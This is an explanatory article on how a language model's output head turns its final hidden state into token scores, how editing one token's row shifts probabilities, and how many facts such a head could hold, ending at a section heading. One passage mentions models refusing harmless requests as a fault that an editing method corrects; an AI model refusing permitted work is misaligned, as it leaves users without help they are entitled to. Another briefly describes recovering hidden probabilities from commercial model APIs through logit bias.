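# Factual knowledge and the output head of a language model: how one token's logit can be raised without changing other answers

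## How a language model turns its last hidden state into a word

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, most of which use the transformer, a design from 2017. When asked for the capital of Australia, a model passes the question through dozens of layers of learned numbers rather than looking up the answer in a table. A final matrix, the output head, then gives each entry in the model's vocabulary a score, and the model usually outputs the entry with the highest score. Because the head acts last, raising the right word's score there can correct a wrong answer. Whether this changes the model's factual knowledge, and whether its other answers stay the same, depends on what the head contributes to a factual answer.

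### Tokens and layers

Before the model runs, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which includes whole words, fragments of words, digits and punctuation. One common way to build the vocabulary is to start from single characters and repeatedly merge the most frequent neighbouring pair. A teaching series from the University of New Mexico gives vocabulary sizes of 100,277 tokens for the GPT-4 tokenizer and 200,019 for a newer one from OpenAI. Common words tend to be single tokens, often with the preceding space included, while rare words tend to be split into several. Much of the splitting is accidental. For example, the guide *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) points out that 127 is one token and 677 is two.

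Inside the model each token becomes a vector, that is, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the hidden state at that token's position, and every layer then adds something to it. For a sense of scale, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has an attention part and a part known as the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block). If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the state that enters layer $\ell$, the state that leaves it is

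$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

with $a_\ell$ the attention output and $m_\ell$ the MLP output. Later layers can cancel what earlier ones wrote, but only by adding its opposite. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the only channel through which the parts of a transformer communicate, since every part reads from it and adds to it.

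Attention moves information between positions. In the prompt "The capital of Australia is", the attention part at the last word takes a weighted sum over the states at that position and all earlier ones, and computes the weights from the states themselves. Something about Australia can thereby reach the place where the answer is due. The MLP, by contrast, works on one position at a time. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it as a sum over neurons:

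$$m = \sum_u g(x \cdot k_u)\, v_u$$

Each neuron $u$ compares the incoming state $x$ with its own input vector $k_u$, passes the result through a nonlinear function $g$, and adds its output vector $v_u$, scaled by the value of $g$. In this form, the MLP resembles a memory in which $k_u$ is the key that selects an association and $v_u$ is the value returned.

A language model predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last position of the prompt. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the last is the only one with access to the whole prompt.

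### From the final hidden state to a token

Before the output head, a final normalisation brings the vector to a standard length. LayerNorm, the older version, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and many later models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both give a vector of $d$ numbers a length of about $\sqrt{d}$ (64 for a state of 4,096). Learned factors then stretch or shrink the individual entries to produce the final hidden state, $h$. Because the length has been standardised, $h$ differs between prompts mostly in direction.

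The output head is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. It also goes by the names LM head, unembedding matrix and readout, and many papers write it on its side, so that the rows become columns. Token $t$ has the output row $w_t$, which is as long as $h$, and the token's score, its logit, is the dot product of the two:

$$z_t = w_t \cdot h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_{t,i}\, h_i$$

To compute a token's logit, the model multiplies the hidden state by the token's list of numbers in the output head, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Some models also add a constant for each token. With GPT-4's vocabulary and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the head would contain about 411 million numbers, 4,096 for each token.

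Since the hidden state is a sum, a logit is a sum as well. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando et al., 2023) uses this fact to split a token's logit into the contributions of single attention heads and MLPs. Each contribution is the dot product of what that part added to the stream and the token's row. The split is exact only if one treats the scaling in the final normalisation as a constant. Still, it shows that Canberra's row alone can't produce a high logit for Canberra, because the earlier layers have to add something to the stream that matches the row.

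In models with tied embeddings, the same matrix supplies the vectors for incoming tokens and the rows that score outgoing ones. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, list GPT-2 and GPT2-XL as tied and Pythia and GPT-J as untied, and note that tied embeddings are gradually becoming less common in newer models. Changing a token's row in a tied model also changes how the model reads that token in a prompt.

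The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The ratio of token $a$'s probability to token $b$'s is $e^{z_a - z_b}$, because the shared denominator cancels. The ratio therefore depends only on the difference between their logits, which equals $(w_a - w_b)\cdot h$. When $a$ is the leading token on a prompt and $b$ is a given rival, this difference is called the margin.

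Australia's capital makes a good test case because it has an obvious rival, Sydney. *TinyHelen's First Curriculum* (2025) reproduces an encyclopedia paragraph that names Canberra as the capital and Sydney as the largest city in the same sentence, and both names will have appeared near "Australia" very often in a model's training data. In a transcript from *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a small reasoning model writes "Sydney, which is the capital" while working on a question about the Opera House. This could be an easy mistake, or it could refer to New South Wales, whose capital is Sydney.

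Suppose a model chooses among only three tokens, with invented logits of 15 for Canberra, 13 for Sydney and 11 for Melbourne. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. Greedy decoding takes the top token, so it always prints Canberra. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it prints Sydney in about 12 runs out of 100. If Sydney's logit rises by 1, Canberra still leads by 1 and greedy decoding still prints it. But Sydney's probability more than doubles, to 26.5 per cent, and Canberra's falls to 72.1 per cent even though its logit is unchanged. Testing with greedy decoding will not reveal this change, but users of a chatbot that samples may well notice it.

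### Answers longer than one token

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Australia, capital, Canberra". The prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model has to produce the object. Another example is "men's 100 metres, world record holder, Usain Bolt". Men's Fitness' *100m world record* (2026) gives Bolt's time as 9.58 seconds, set in Berlin in August 2009, and reports that the record still stood in November 2026. It also lists Asafa Powell's 9.74 from 2007. Text from that year would name Powell as the record holder, so he can serve as the rival answer here.

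"Canberra" may be a single token, depending on the tokenizer, and for simplicity the arithmetic above assumed that it is. "Usain Bolt" is at least two in GPT-style tokenizers, which don't merge words across a space, and "Usain" may itself come in pieces. There is then no output row for "Usain Bolt". At the first step the head can only pick the opening piece of the name. The model appends that piece to the prompt and runs all its layers again to get the next one. If the answer consists of tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_n$, its probability is a product:

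$$P(t_1, \ldots, t_n \mid \text{prompt}) = P(t_1 \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(t_2 \mid \text{prompt}, t_1) \times \cdots$$

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found that only about a tenth of the questions in three English test sets have a one-token answer. In longer answers, most of the difficulty seems to be in producing the first token. When Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, followed correct answers such as "New York City" through the layers, the first token took more layers to emerge than the second or third.

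Sok and colleagues gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue by greedy decoding. On answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, whereas a random first token made accuracy worse. A model might complete "Us" to "Usain Bolt" because few famous names begin that way, and Sok and colleagues acknowledge that a correction by itself doesn't prove the model had the fact. But success also depended on how highly the model had ranked the right first token unaided. Supplying that token corrected about two-thirds of the errors in which it had ranked second to fifth, and under a third of those in which it had ranked below the top thousand. Raising a logit is therefore more promising when the right first token already ranks near the top, since the model can often finish the name on its own.

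### Ways to read a hidden state, and standards for an edit

The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the output head to the hidden state from an earlier layer. It shows which token the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. A linear probe is a less strict test because it doesn't depend on the output head. Instead, a researcher trains a separate linear classifier to recover a particular fact from the hidden state, such as which country the prompt is about.

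A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so Ferrando and colleagues treat probe accuracy only as evidence of correlation. The logit lens can miss information that is present in a form the head can't decode. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) compared it with a lens that includes a trained correction for each layer, using two models with 32 billion parameters. The logit lens almost never identified the model's eventual token until the last phase of the network, while the corrected lens ranked that token first at about 20 per cent of positions from the first layer on.

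That early figure does not show that the model knows facts early. The test text was ordinary prose and code, which contain many easily guessed tokens. Gupta and colleagues found that in the first layer of another model, Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up over three-quarters of the top guesses. A guess of "the" is much more likely to be right in ordinary text than a guess of "Canberra".

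An edit changes a model's weights so that the model gives a new object for an existing subject and relation. Suppose someone edits a model so that it gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. The edit has efficacy if the prompt it was made for now yields Sydney. It has generalisation if a rewording does too, such as "Which city is Australia's capital?" It has locality if unrelated answers stay the same, so that New Zealand's capital is still Wellington. Papers name these properties differently. Cho and colleagues use "reliability" for efficacy and "specificity" for locality. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, also use "specificity", but they use "locality" to mean that the edit changes few parameters.

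### Three meanings of "stored in the head"

The claim that the output head stores Australia's capital could mean that the head's weights contain the link between Australia and Canberra. It could also mean that the head computes the answer, and that nothing earlier in the model has got from Australia and "capital" to Canberra on this prompt. The weakest reading is that earlier layers find the answer and the head turns it into a word by giving one token a higher score than any other token.

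The weakest reading is true of every answer because of how the model is built, but it is easy to mistake for the stronger ones. Removing Canberra's row from the head would stop the model from printing that token on any prompt, including one that only asks it to copy the word. This would show that the model needs the row to say "Canberra", but not where it stores its knowledge of geography.

Some evidence supports these distinctions. Sok and colleagues found that models often solve a question by reasoning at length after answering it wrong directly, so an association can be in the weights without reaching the output. Lombardo and colleagues found that the last layers write the winning token into a form that aligns with the output head, which suggests that selecting a token differs from making it readable by the output head.

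The stronger readings depend on what the final hidden state contains. It may already encode "Canberra", in which case the head only translates it into a word. Or it may encode "Australia" and "capital", and then Canberra's row would have to supply the link by matching that combination. Distinguishing these cases takes evidence from other prompts and from earlier layers, because whenever the model prints Canberra, the state by definition matches Canberra's row better than any other. Most studies that trace factual recall place it in the MLPs of the middle layers, well before the head.

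## What changing one row of the output head does to every answer

Only softmax and the choice of a token come after the output head, so anyone who changes Canberra's row can calculate the effect on every answer without knowing where the model stores facts about geography. The calculation assumes untied embeddings.

### One logit moves and the rest stay put

During training, a token's logit can change because its output row has changed or because the final hidden state has. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, write the difference between two checkpoints of a model as

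$$\Delta z_t = \Delta h\cdot w_t + h\cdot \Delta w_t + \Delta h\cdot \Delta w_t$$

An edit to one row of a finished model leaves the final hidden state on any given prompt as it was. With $\Delta h = 0$, only the middle term survives. If the edit adds a vector $u$ to token $t$'s row, the token's new logit is

$$z_t' = (w_t + u)\cdot h = z_t + D, \qquad D = u\cdot h$$

Every other logit stays exactly the same, for an edit of any size and on any prompt, because no other row has changed. $D$ varies between prompts because $h$ does. It is zero when $h$ is perpendicular to $u$. When the angle between them is greater than 90 degrees, $D$ is negative and the edit lowers the logit it was meant to raise.

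The edit adds to the output head a matrix with $u$ in the row for token $t$ and zeros everywhere else. This is a rank-one update, meaning that one output direction (token $t$) and one input direction ($u$) describe it completely.

Probabilities are less stable than logits, because softmax divides every token's term by a shared total, $S$. If token $t$ has probability $p$, its own term is $pS$. The edit multiplies that term by $e^D$ and leaves the others alone, so the total grows to $S\,(1 + p(e^D - 1))$. The new probability of $t$, and of any other token that used to have probability $q$, is then

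$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{D}}{1 + p\,(e^{D}-1)}, \qquad q' = \frac{q}{1 + p\,(e^{D}-1)}$$

The probabilities of all the other tokens shrink by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. If Sydney was five times as likely as Melbourne before the edit, it still is afterwards. The edited token's odds, $p/(1-p)$, are multiplied by $e^D$, where $D$ is the change in its logit.

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.001 on a prompt where another token leads with 0.60, and $D$ is 5. Since $e^5$ is about 148, the denominator is about 1.147. The token rises to about 0.13 and the leader falls to about 0.52. Of the token's gain of 0.128, 0.077 comes from the leader and the rest from all the other tokens together. If the token instead started at one in a million, the same $D$ would raise it only to about 0.00015, which few users would notice. How much an unwanted rise matters therefore depends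 on how plausible the token already was.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used this rescaling to recover probabilities that commercial services hide. Some services report only the few most likely tokens but let users add a fixed amount to the logits of tokens they choose. Finlayson and colleagues raised a hidden token until it appeared in the list and then ran the formula backwards. For one token it reads

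$$p = \frac{p'}{e^{D} - p'(e^{D}-1)}$$

With $p' = 0.129$ and $D = 5$, this recovers 0.001. They also used the constant ratios to identify which copy of a model had answered, because OpenAI's service sometimes returned different probabilities for the same query, apparently from several slightly different copies. The gap between the log-probabilities of two unraised tokens identified the copy, since the added amount cannot change that gap.

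The ratios hold for the full softmax. But many chatbots sample only from a short list of the most likely tokens, and raising one token can push another off that list.

### The margin decides whether the top answer changes

Suppose the top token leads $t$ by a margin $m$. Only $t$'s logit changes, so $t$ takes first place only where $D$ exceeds $m$, and no third token can take first place. If $t$ was already leading, the top answer changes only where $D$ is negative and larger in size than $t$'s lead.

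In the example above, the margin is the logarithm of 0.60/0.001, or about 6.4. Raising the logit by 5 doesn't close it, so greedy decoding gives the same answer as before, but sampling now picks the token in about 13 of 100 runs instead of one in 1,000. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) describes a search for the smallest addition to a word's logit that makes it the top answer, which is the word's margin.

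Some of the best measurements of margins in practice come from work on rounding errors. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, which round differently and so change every logit slightly. The chosen token changes when another token's logit gains more on the top token's than the gap between them. With a model of 1.1 billion parameters, 59 of 100 maths problems produced different texts in the two formats. At the token where the texts first differed, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases it was zero. At comparable points in the problems where the texts were identical, the median gap was 5.9.

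An edit that raises a token's logit by 1 would thus be too small to change many of the model's choices but large enough to change others. However, the gap between the top two tokens is only a lower bound on the top token's lead over Canberra, which is rarely the runner-up in a maths problem, for example. The prompts at risk are those where the edited token's logit is already close to the highest, which for Canberra means questions about Australian cities and governments.

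### Three ways to choose the change

Let $h^*$ be the final hidden state on the prompt to correct, and suppose that adding $u$ to the token's row should raise its logit by 1 on that prompt. Then $u\cdot h^* = 1$, which is one equation in thousands of unknowns, so infinitely many vectors satisfy it. They all have the same effect on the target prompt but different effects on other prompts.

The crudest option is a constant bias, which adds 1 to the token's logit on every prompt, related or not. Strictly speaking, this doesn't change the row, but a head that already has a constant for each token can include it there. The worked example below shows how changing the row can have a similar effect.

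Another option is to point $u$ along the target state itself, $u = h^*/(h^*\cdot h^*)$. In training, as He and colleagues describe it, each prediction similarly pulls the correct token's row towards the hidden state, and it also pushes all the other rows away. With this $u$, the rise on another prompt is $D = (h\cdot h^*)/(h^*\cdot h^*)$. Because the final normalisation gives states similar lengths, $D$ is close to the cosine of the angle between the two states, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Prompts whose states are similar to $h^*$ therefore get most of the rise.

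One can do better by deciding which prompts to protect. Collect their final hidden states $h_1, \ldots, h_n$ and form the second-moment matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i h_i^{\top}$$

whose entries are the average products of pairs of coordinates. The average squared rise on the protected prompts is then $u^{\top} C u$, and the task is to make it as small as possible while keeping the rise on the target at 1. This is a least-squares problem with one constraint. The standard method introduces a multiplier $\lambda$ and looks for the point where the derivative of

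$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,u^{\top} C u - \lambda\,(u\cdot h^* - 1)$$

with respect to $u$ is zero. That gives $Cu = \lambda h^*$, and so $u = \lambda\, C^{-1}h^*$ if $C$ has an inverse. Putting this into the constraint gives $\lambda = 1/(h^{*\top}C^{-1}h^*)$, and therefore

$$u = \frac{C^{-1}h^*}{h^{*\top}C^{-1}h^*}$$

Raising the logit by $\delta$ instead of 1 multiplies the change to the row by $\delta$. The remaining average squared disturbance is $\delta^2/(h^{*\top}C^{-1}h^*)$, which one can calculate before editing the model. It is small when the target state has a large component in directions where the protected states have almost none.

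*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) derives the same formula for a matrix inside an MLP layer, with $C$ estimated from Wikipedia text. It presents the formula as classical least squares combined with an update rule from earlier work on image-generating networks. This version writes a whole output vector at once, and if that vector specifies a rise in one token's logit and no change in the others, the formula reduces to the row formula above. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) distinguishes the constraint, which guarantees the edit, from the quantity being minimised, which only limits the harm.

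The formula limits the disturbance to protected states but can't always remove it. If the target state is a weighted sum of protected states, any $u$ that has a zero dot product with all of them also has a zero dot product with the target, so complete protection would leave the target logit unchanged. A model with a 4,096-dimensional state can have at most 4,096 linearly independent states, so a protected sample much larger than that will usually leave no free direction for $u$. The formula then spreads the disturbance as thinly as it can. How quickly many such edits begin to interfere with one another depends on the head's capacity.

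### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and three dimensions instead of thousands. A model wrongly gives Sydney as Australia's capital. Its final hidden state is (2, 1, 0) on the capital prompt, (2, 0, 1) on a prompt about the largest city, and (2, 0, 0.2) on a vague prompt such as "A famous Australian city is". In the output head, Sydney's row is (1, 1, 1) and Canberra's is (1, 0.5, −1).

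On the capital prompt, Sydney's logit is 3 and Canberra's is 2.5, so Sydney leads by 0.5. We want to raise Canberra's logit by 1 on this prompt. Sydney should remain the answer on the largest-city prompt, where it leads Canberra by a safe margin of 2. Suppose it should also remain the answer on the vague prompt, where it leads by only 0.4.

| Prompt | Sydney | Canberra before | Canberra with a bias of 1 | Canberra with $u$ = (0.4, 0.2, 0) | Canberra with $u$ = (0, 1, 0) |
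|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Largest city | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Vague | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

All three edits correct the answer to the capital prompt. The bias also changes the answer to the vague prompt to Canberra, because it raises Canberra's logit by 1 and the gap was only 0.4. The vector (0.4, 0.2, 0), which points in the same direction as the hidden state for the capital prompt, raises Canberra's logit on the vague prompt by 0.8, so it changes that answer too. Only (0, 1, 0) has no effect on either of the other prompts.

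No edit changes the top answer to the largest-city prompt, but some make Canberra more likely. If the model had only these two tokens to choose from, it would sample Canberra 12 per cent of the time before any edit, 27 per cent with the bias, and 23 per cent with the edit along the capital state.

The formula gives the vector (0, 1, 0) only as a limit. Both protected states are zero in the second coordinate, so the $C$ built from them has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a small number $\varepsilon$ to each diagonal entry. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and without the division by $n$, which cancels from $u$ when $\varepsilon$ is zero, the formula gives roughly (0.008, 0.984, −0.018). The result approaches (0, 1, 0) as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. The edit ends up in the second coordinate because only that coordinate distinguishes the capital prompt from the protected prompts.

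All three states also have a 2 in the first coordinate, so an edit with $u = (0.5, 0, 0)$ would raise Canberra's logit by exactly 1 on each prompt. In this way, a head without a separate constant for each token can still add a constant to a token's logit.

### Shifting the hidden state moves every logit

Instead of changing a row, one could add a vector $s$ to the final hidden state. This changes each token's logit by $w_v\cdot s$, so in general every logit moves. Adding the same $s$ on every prompt is equivalent to giving each token its own constant bias. In the example, the shortest $s$ that raises Canberra's logit by 1 is about (0.44, 0.22, −0.44), which also raises Sydney's by 0.22.

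With a large vocabulary, there is generally no $s$ that changes only one logit. The logits are the head's matrix times a vector of $d$ numbers, so every set of logits the model can produce lies in a space of at most $d$ dimensions, as Finlayson and colleagues prove. For GPT-4's vocabulary and a state of 4,096 numbers, the space would have at most 4,096 dimensions out of about 100,000. A row edit avoids this limit because it changes the head, which defines the space.

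Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, worked out how much of a single-token request survives. They wanted to stop models from reciting training text, and did so by changing the output vectors of MLP neurons. For each vector they looked for the change that would come closest to moving one token's score by $\delta$ and all others by zero. In the notation used here, with one row per token in the head $W$, the solution is

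$$s = \delta\,(W^{\top}W)^{-1} w_t$$

This edit uses $W^{\top}W$ where a row edit uses $C$, and it protects other tokens rather than other prompts. It achieves only a fraction $c_t = w_t^{\top}(W^{\top}W)^{-1}w_t$ of the requested change. The fraction lies between 0 and 1. If the head has full rank, the fractions for the whole vocabulary add up to $d$, so the average would be about 4 per cent with the GPT-4 figures.

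Some tokens do much better than that average. In OLMo-7B, an open model, Hakimi and colleagues edited 585 passages with the simpler version of their method. The median fraction was 20 per cent or more for 256 of them. Repeated sampling and search could still extract 43 per cent of these, and all 28 passages with a fraction under 5 per cent. Hakimi and colleagues point out that the groups also differed in other ways, so the fraction may not explain the whole difference. Their stronger version, which makes up to five updates per passage, also damaged 19 per cent of the other contexts tested that needed the same tokens.

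A change to the state can also adapt to the prompt. *HeadEdit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) weakens or reverses the part of the final hidden state that lies in a few chosen directions. If the columns of $V$ are those directions and $\alpha$ is the strength, the logits change by $-\alpha\,(WV)(V^{\top}h)$. This is equivalent to a low-rank edit of the whole head that changes practically every row. *HeadEdit* targets broad faults such as refusing harmless requests, where nobody could list in advance all the tokens whose logits need to go up or down.

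For a fault of that kind, it helps if an edit affects many tokens. In an experiment with a small Qwen model, *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) used five swear words to choose directions in the hidden state, then tested the edit on other swear words. Subtracting those directions from the state made the model prefer a harmless alternative in all 23 cases where it had preferred the swear word. Lowering the scores of the original five words changed none of the 23. A row edit is better suited to correcting one capital city because it affects so few tokens.

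### Where the protection fails

Real hidden states share a strong component, like the 2 in the first coordinate of the example. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models each state as a fixed vector $\mu$ plus noise and reports that two random states from the same layer often have a cosine above 0.5. If an edit points along the target state and raises a token's logit by 5 there, it would raise that logit by about 2.5 on a prompt whose state has a cosine of 0.5 with the target, which multiplies the token's odds by about 12. But the output head uses only the final hidden state, where cosines can be much lower than in earlier layers. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), average cosines exceeded 0.85 halfway through every model tested but dropped sharply in the last two layers in four of the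 five model families.

The least-disturbance formula deals with most of this. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, with variance $\sigma^2$ in each, then $C = \mu\mu^{\top} + \sigma^2 I$ and

$$C^{-1}h^* = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left(h^* - \frac{\mu\cdot h^*}{\sigma^2 + \mu\cdot\mu}\,\mu\right)$$

When $\mu$ is strong, this is the target state with nearly all of the common component removed. The rise on an unrelated prompt would then be around $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the rise on the target, or about 0.08 for a rise of 5 in a 4,096-dimensional state. However, little of $h^*$ may be left, and the shorter the remainder, the longer $u$ must be to produce the same rise on the target. A long $u$ can produce large rises on prompts unlike any in the protected sample.

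Edits also have a systematic effect on related prompts. Suppose that the prompt "The capital of New South Wales is" gives the state (2, 0.9, 0.1) in the worked example. Sydney is correct there and leads Canberra by 3 to 2.35. The edit (0, 1, 0), which left the other answers in the table unchanged, raises Canberra by 0.9 on this prompt and makes the model wrong. Adding the prompt to the protected set barely helps, because the two capital prompts have such similar states that the formula still raises Canberra by 0.89. A smaller edit does help. Raising Canberra by 0.6 instead of 1 on the Australia prompt still corrects that answer, by 3.1 to 3, and Sydney stays ahead on the New South Wales prompt, by 3 to 2.89.

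The formula doesn't include margins, so it treats a rise of 0.5 as equally bad whether a prompt's margin is 6 or 0.4. A more careful method would require $u\cdot h_i < m_i$ for each protected prompt $i$, where $m_i$ is the leading token's margin over the edited token. These conditions are linear, so ordinary optimisation software can find a suitable $u$ or show that none exists. Even this method would protect only greedy answers, and only on the prompts included.

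An edit that leaves other answers unchanged may fail on rewordings of its own question. Suppose "Which city is Australia's capital?" gives the state (2, 0.3, 0.1), where Sydney leads Canberra by 2.4 to 2.05. The edit (0, 1, 0) raises Canberra only to 2.35, which isn't enough. The bias and the edit along the target state both correct this rewording, because they raise Canberra's logit on more prompts. An edit that removes everything the target shares with other prompts may also remove what it shares with its own paraphrases, so locality can reduce generalisation. Requiring a rise on several wordings at once can help, but it uses up more of the available directions. Averaging also helps a little. Meng and colleagues average the vector that selects a fact over 50 random openings placed before the subject's name, which allows for different preceding text but not for a different question.

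When the gap between the top two tokens is tiny, almost any change to the logits can change the answer. Du and colleagues found a gap below 0.001 at roughly 1 per cent of generation steps. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that reasoning models often have minimal gaps, and that BF16 has only 7 fraction bits, compared with 10 for FP16. Between 8 and 16, BF16 can represent only multiples of 1/16, which helps explain the exact ties. Rounding can therefore erase a very small edit or enlarge it.

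This also makes it easy to blame an edit for changes it didn't cause. Someone who compares answers before and after an edit has to keep the number format, the graphics processor, the batch size and even the date the same. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the standard prompt template of Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, which alone could make tests run across two days disagree on up to 37.6 per cent of prompts.

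When a name spans several tokens, the edit also affects other names that share its first token. If the tokenizer splits "Usain" into "Us" and "ain", the edit has to raise the logit of "Us", which also begins "Usher". This multiplies the probability of every answer that starts with that token by the same factor. Which name the model then completes depends on its later layers and, slightly, on the edited row, because the edit also raises or lowers the logit of "Us" at the next step.

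The edited row applies at every step, and each step has its own hidden state and its own $D$. After the model has printed "Canberra", the next state may still resemble the one the edit targets, so the model may print the name again. Small increases in probability also add up over a long text. If an edit raises a token's chance from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 at each step, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 sampled tokens rises from 1 per cent to almost 10 per cent.

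Once the edited token replaces another in the output, the guarantee about other logits no longer applies to the rest of the text, because it holds only when both models are given the same preceding words. The rounding experiments give an idea of how much the text can then change. In 24 of the 59 diverging maths problems that Du and colleagues studied, the outputs differed in length, in one case by 236 tokens. In a 3-billion-parameter model, 19 per cent of final answers to the same kind of problem switched between right and wrong.

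With tied embeddings, the guarantee fails sooner because the edited row is also the input embedding for Canberra. If the prompt contains that word, the edit changes the hidden states from that position on, and potentially every logit computed from them. A question that doesn't mention Canberra is unaffected in this way until the model generates the name and it becomes part of the input.

Smaller models are the most likely to use one matrix for both the input embeddings and the output head, so changing a token's output row also changes its input vector. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 as untied. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Qwen3 family ties the matrices up to 4 billion parameters and separates them from 8 billion. It also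 reports that a tied matrix resembles the output head of a comparable untied model more than that model's input matrix. In one pair of models, the average cosine between matching token vectors, after a linear alignment, was 0.72 for the output head and 0.53 for the input matrix. This resemblance doesn't make the edit safer, because the first layer still reads the edited vector.

Giving the model a separate copy of the matrix for output would restore the guarantee. At two bytes per number, the copy would take about a gigabyte for a model with 8 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 128,000, based on a figure from Cooper and colleagues. Leaving the matrix unchanged, storing $u$ separately, and adding $u\cdot h$ to Canberra's logit at each step uses less memory. For a state of 4,096 numbers, this requires storing only 4,096 more numbers.

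## How many facts an output head could hold

One well-chosen row edit has little effect on other prompts. But a head that stored many facts would need many such edits in each row, and their side effects would add up. Capacity theory estimates how many facts the head can hold before those side effects cause wrong answers.

### Interference within a row

A linear associative memory is a matrix that returns a stored item when multiplied by the right key. In the output head, the keys would be final hidden states and the items would be tokens. The simplest storage rule adds the key of each fact to the row of its answer, so the hidden state of the capital prompt goes into Canberra's row. If a row $w$ holds $m$ facts with keys $h_1, \ldots, h_m$, all rescaled to length 1, then its token's logit on the prompt for fact $i$ is

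$$w\cdot h_i = 1 + \sum_{k\neq i} h_k\cdot h_i$$

The 1 comes from the stored fact, and the sum is interference from the other facts in the row. On a prompt with a different answer, the row contributes only interference.

In high dimensions this interference is small because random vectors are nearly perpendicular. The dot product of two random unit vectors is a sum of $d$ products, each with a typical size of $1/d$ and as likely to be negative as positive. These products mostly cancel, leaving a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 1/64 for a state of 4,096 numbers. The terms from different facts cancel in the same way, so the interference from $m$ facts is about $\sqrt{m/d}$. For the same state, the interference is about 0.16 with 100 facts and reaches 1, the size of the signal, with 4,096 facts.

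The correct token's logit also has to exceed the highest logit among all the other tokens. The largest of $V$ random draws from a bell curve lies about $\sqrt{2\ln V}$ standard deviations above the mean, or 4.8 for GPT-4's vocabulary. On a typical prompt, the correct token therefore has the highest logit if $4.8\sqrt{m/d}$ is below 1, which allows about 180 facts per token and 18 million across the vocabulary. Getting practically every prompt right lowers the limit, because a few among millions of prompts will have unusually strong interference. A similar estimate for this case gives roughly 40 facts per token, or 4 million in total.

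These figures are on the high side because they assume random keys and facts spread evenly over all tokens, whereas few tokens begin the name of a capital or a sprinter. They also assume that the head only stores facts, but the same rows have to predict all other text, including punctuation and verbs.

### When the keys are correlated

Real hidden states share common directions, so their interference doesn't cancel. If every pair of keys has a cosine of 0.5, a row with 100 facts gives its token a logit of about 50 on every prompt. This would make no difference if all rows held 100 facts, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. But a row with 110 facts would give its token about 55. Storing the right fact gives a token an advantage of only 0.5, so the most common answers would have the highest logits on every prompt.

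A better storage rule can remove this shared component, much as the least-disturbance formula does for a single edit. The simple sum does worse when the keys' coordinates are correlated, but Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) point out in *Factual recall in linear associative memories* that correlation needn't reduce the best possible capacity. If the keys are Gaussian and their covariance matrix has full rank, one can multiply the memory by a matrix that undoes the correlation.

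Their argument doesn't cover particular prompts with almost identical states. If token $a$ should lead token $b$ by 1 on state $h_1$, and $b$ should lead $a$ by 1 on state $h_2$, then adding the two requirements gives

$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot(h_1 - h_2) \ge 2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lVert w_a - w_b\rVert \ge \frac{2}{\lVert h_1 - h_2\rVert}$$

In the earlier example, the prompts for the capitals of Australia and New South Wales had the states (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0.9, 0.1), which are only 0.14 apart. The rows for Canberra and Sydney would have to differ by a vector of length 14 or more, compared with 2.1 in the original head. A difference that long can produce large changes on other prompts.

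### Capacity theorems for a matrix below the head

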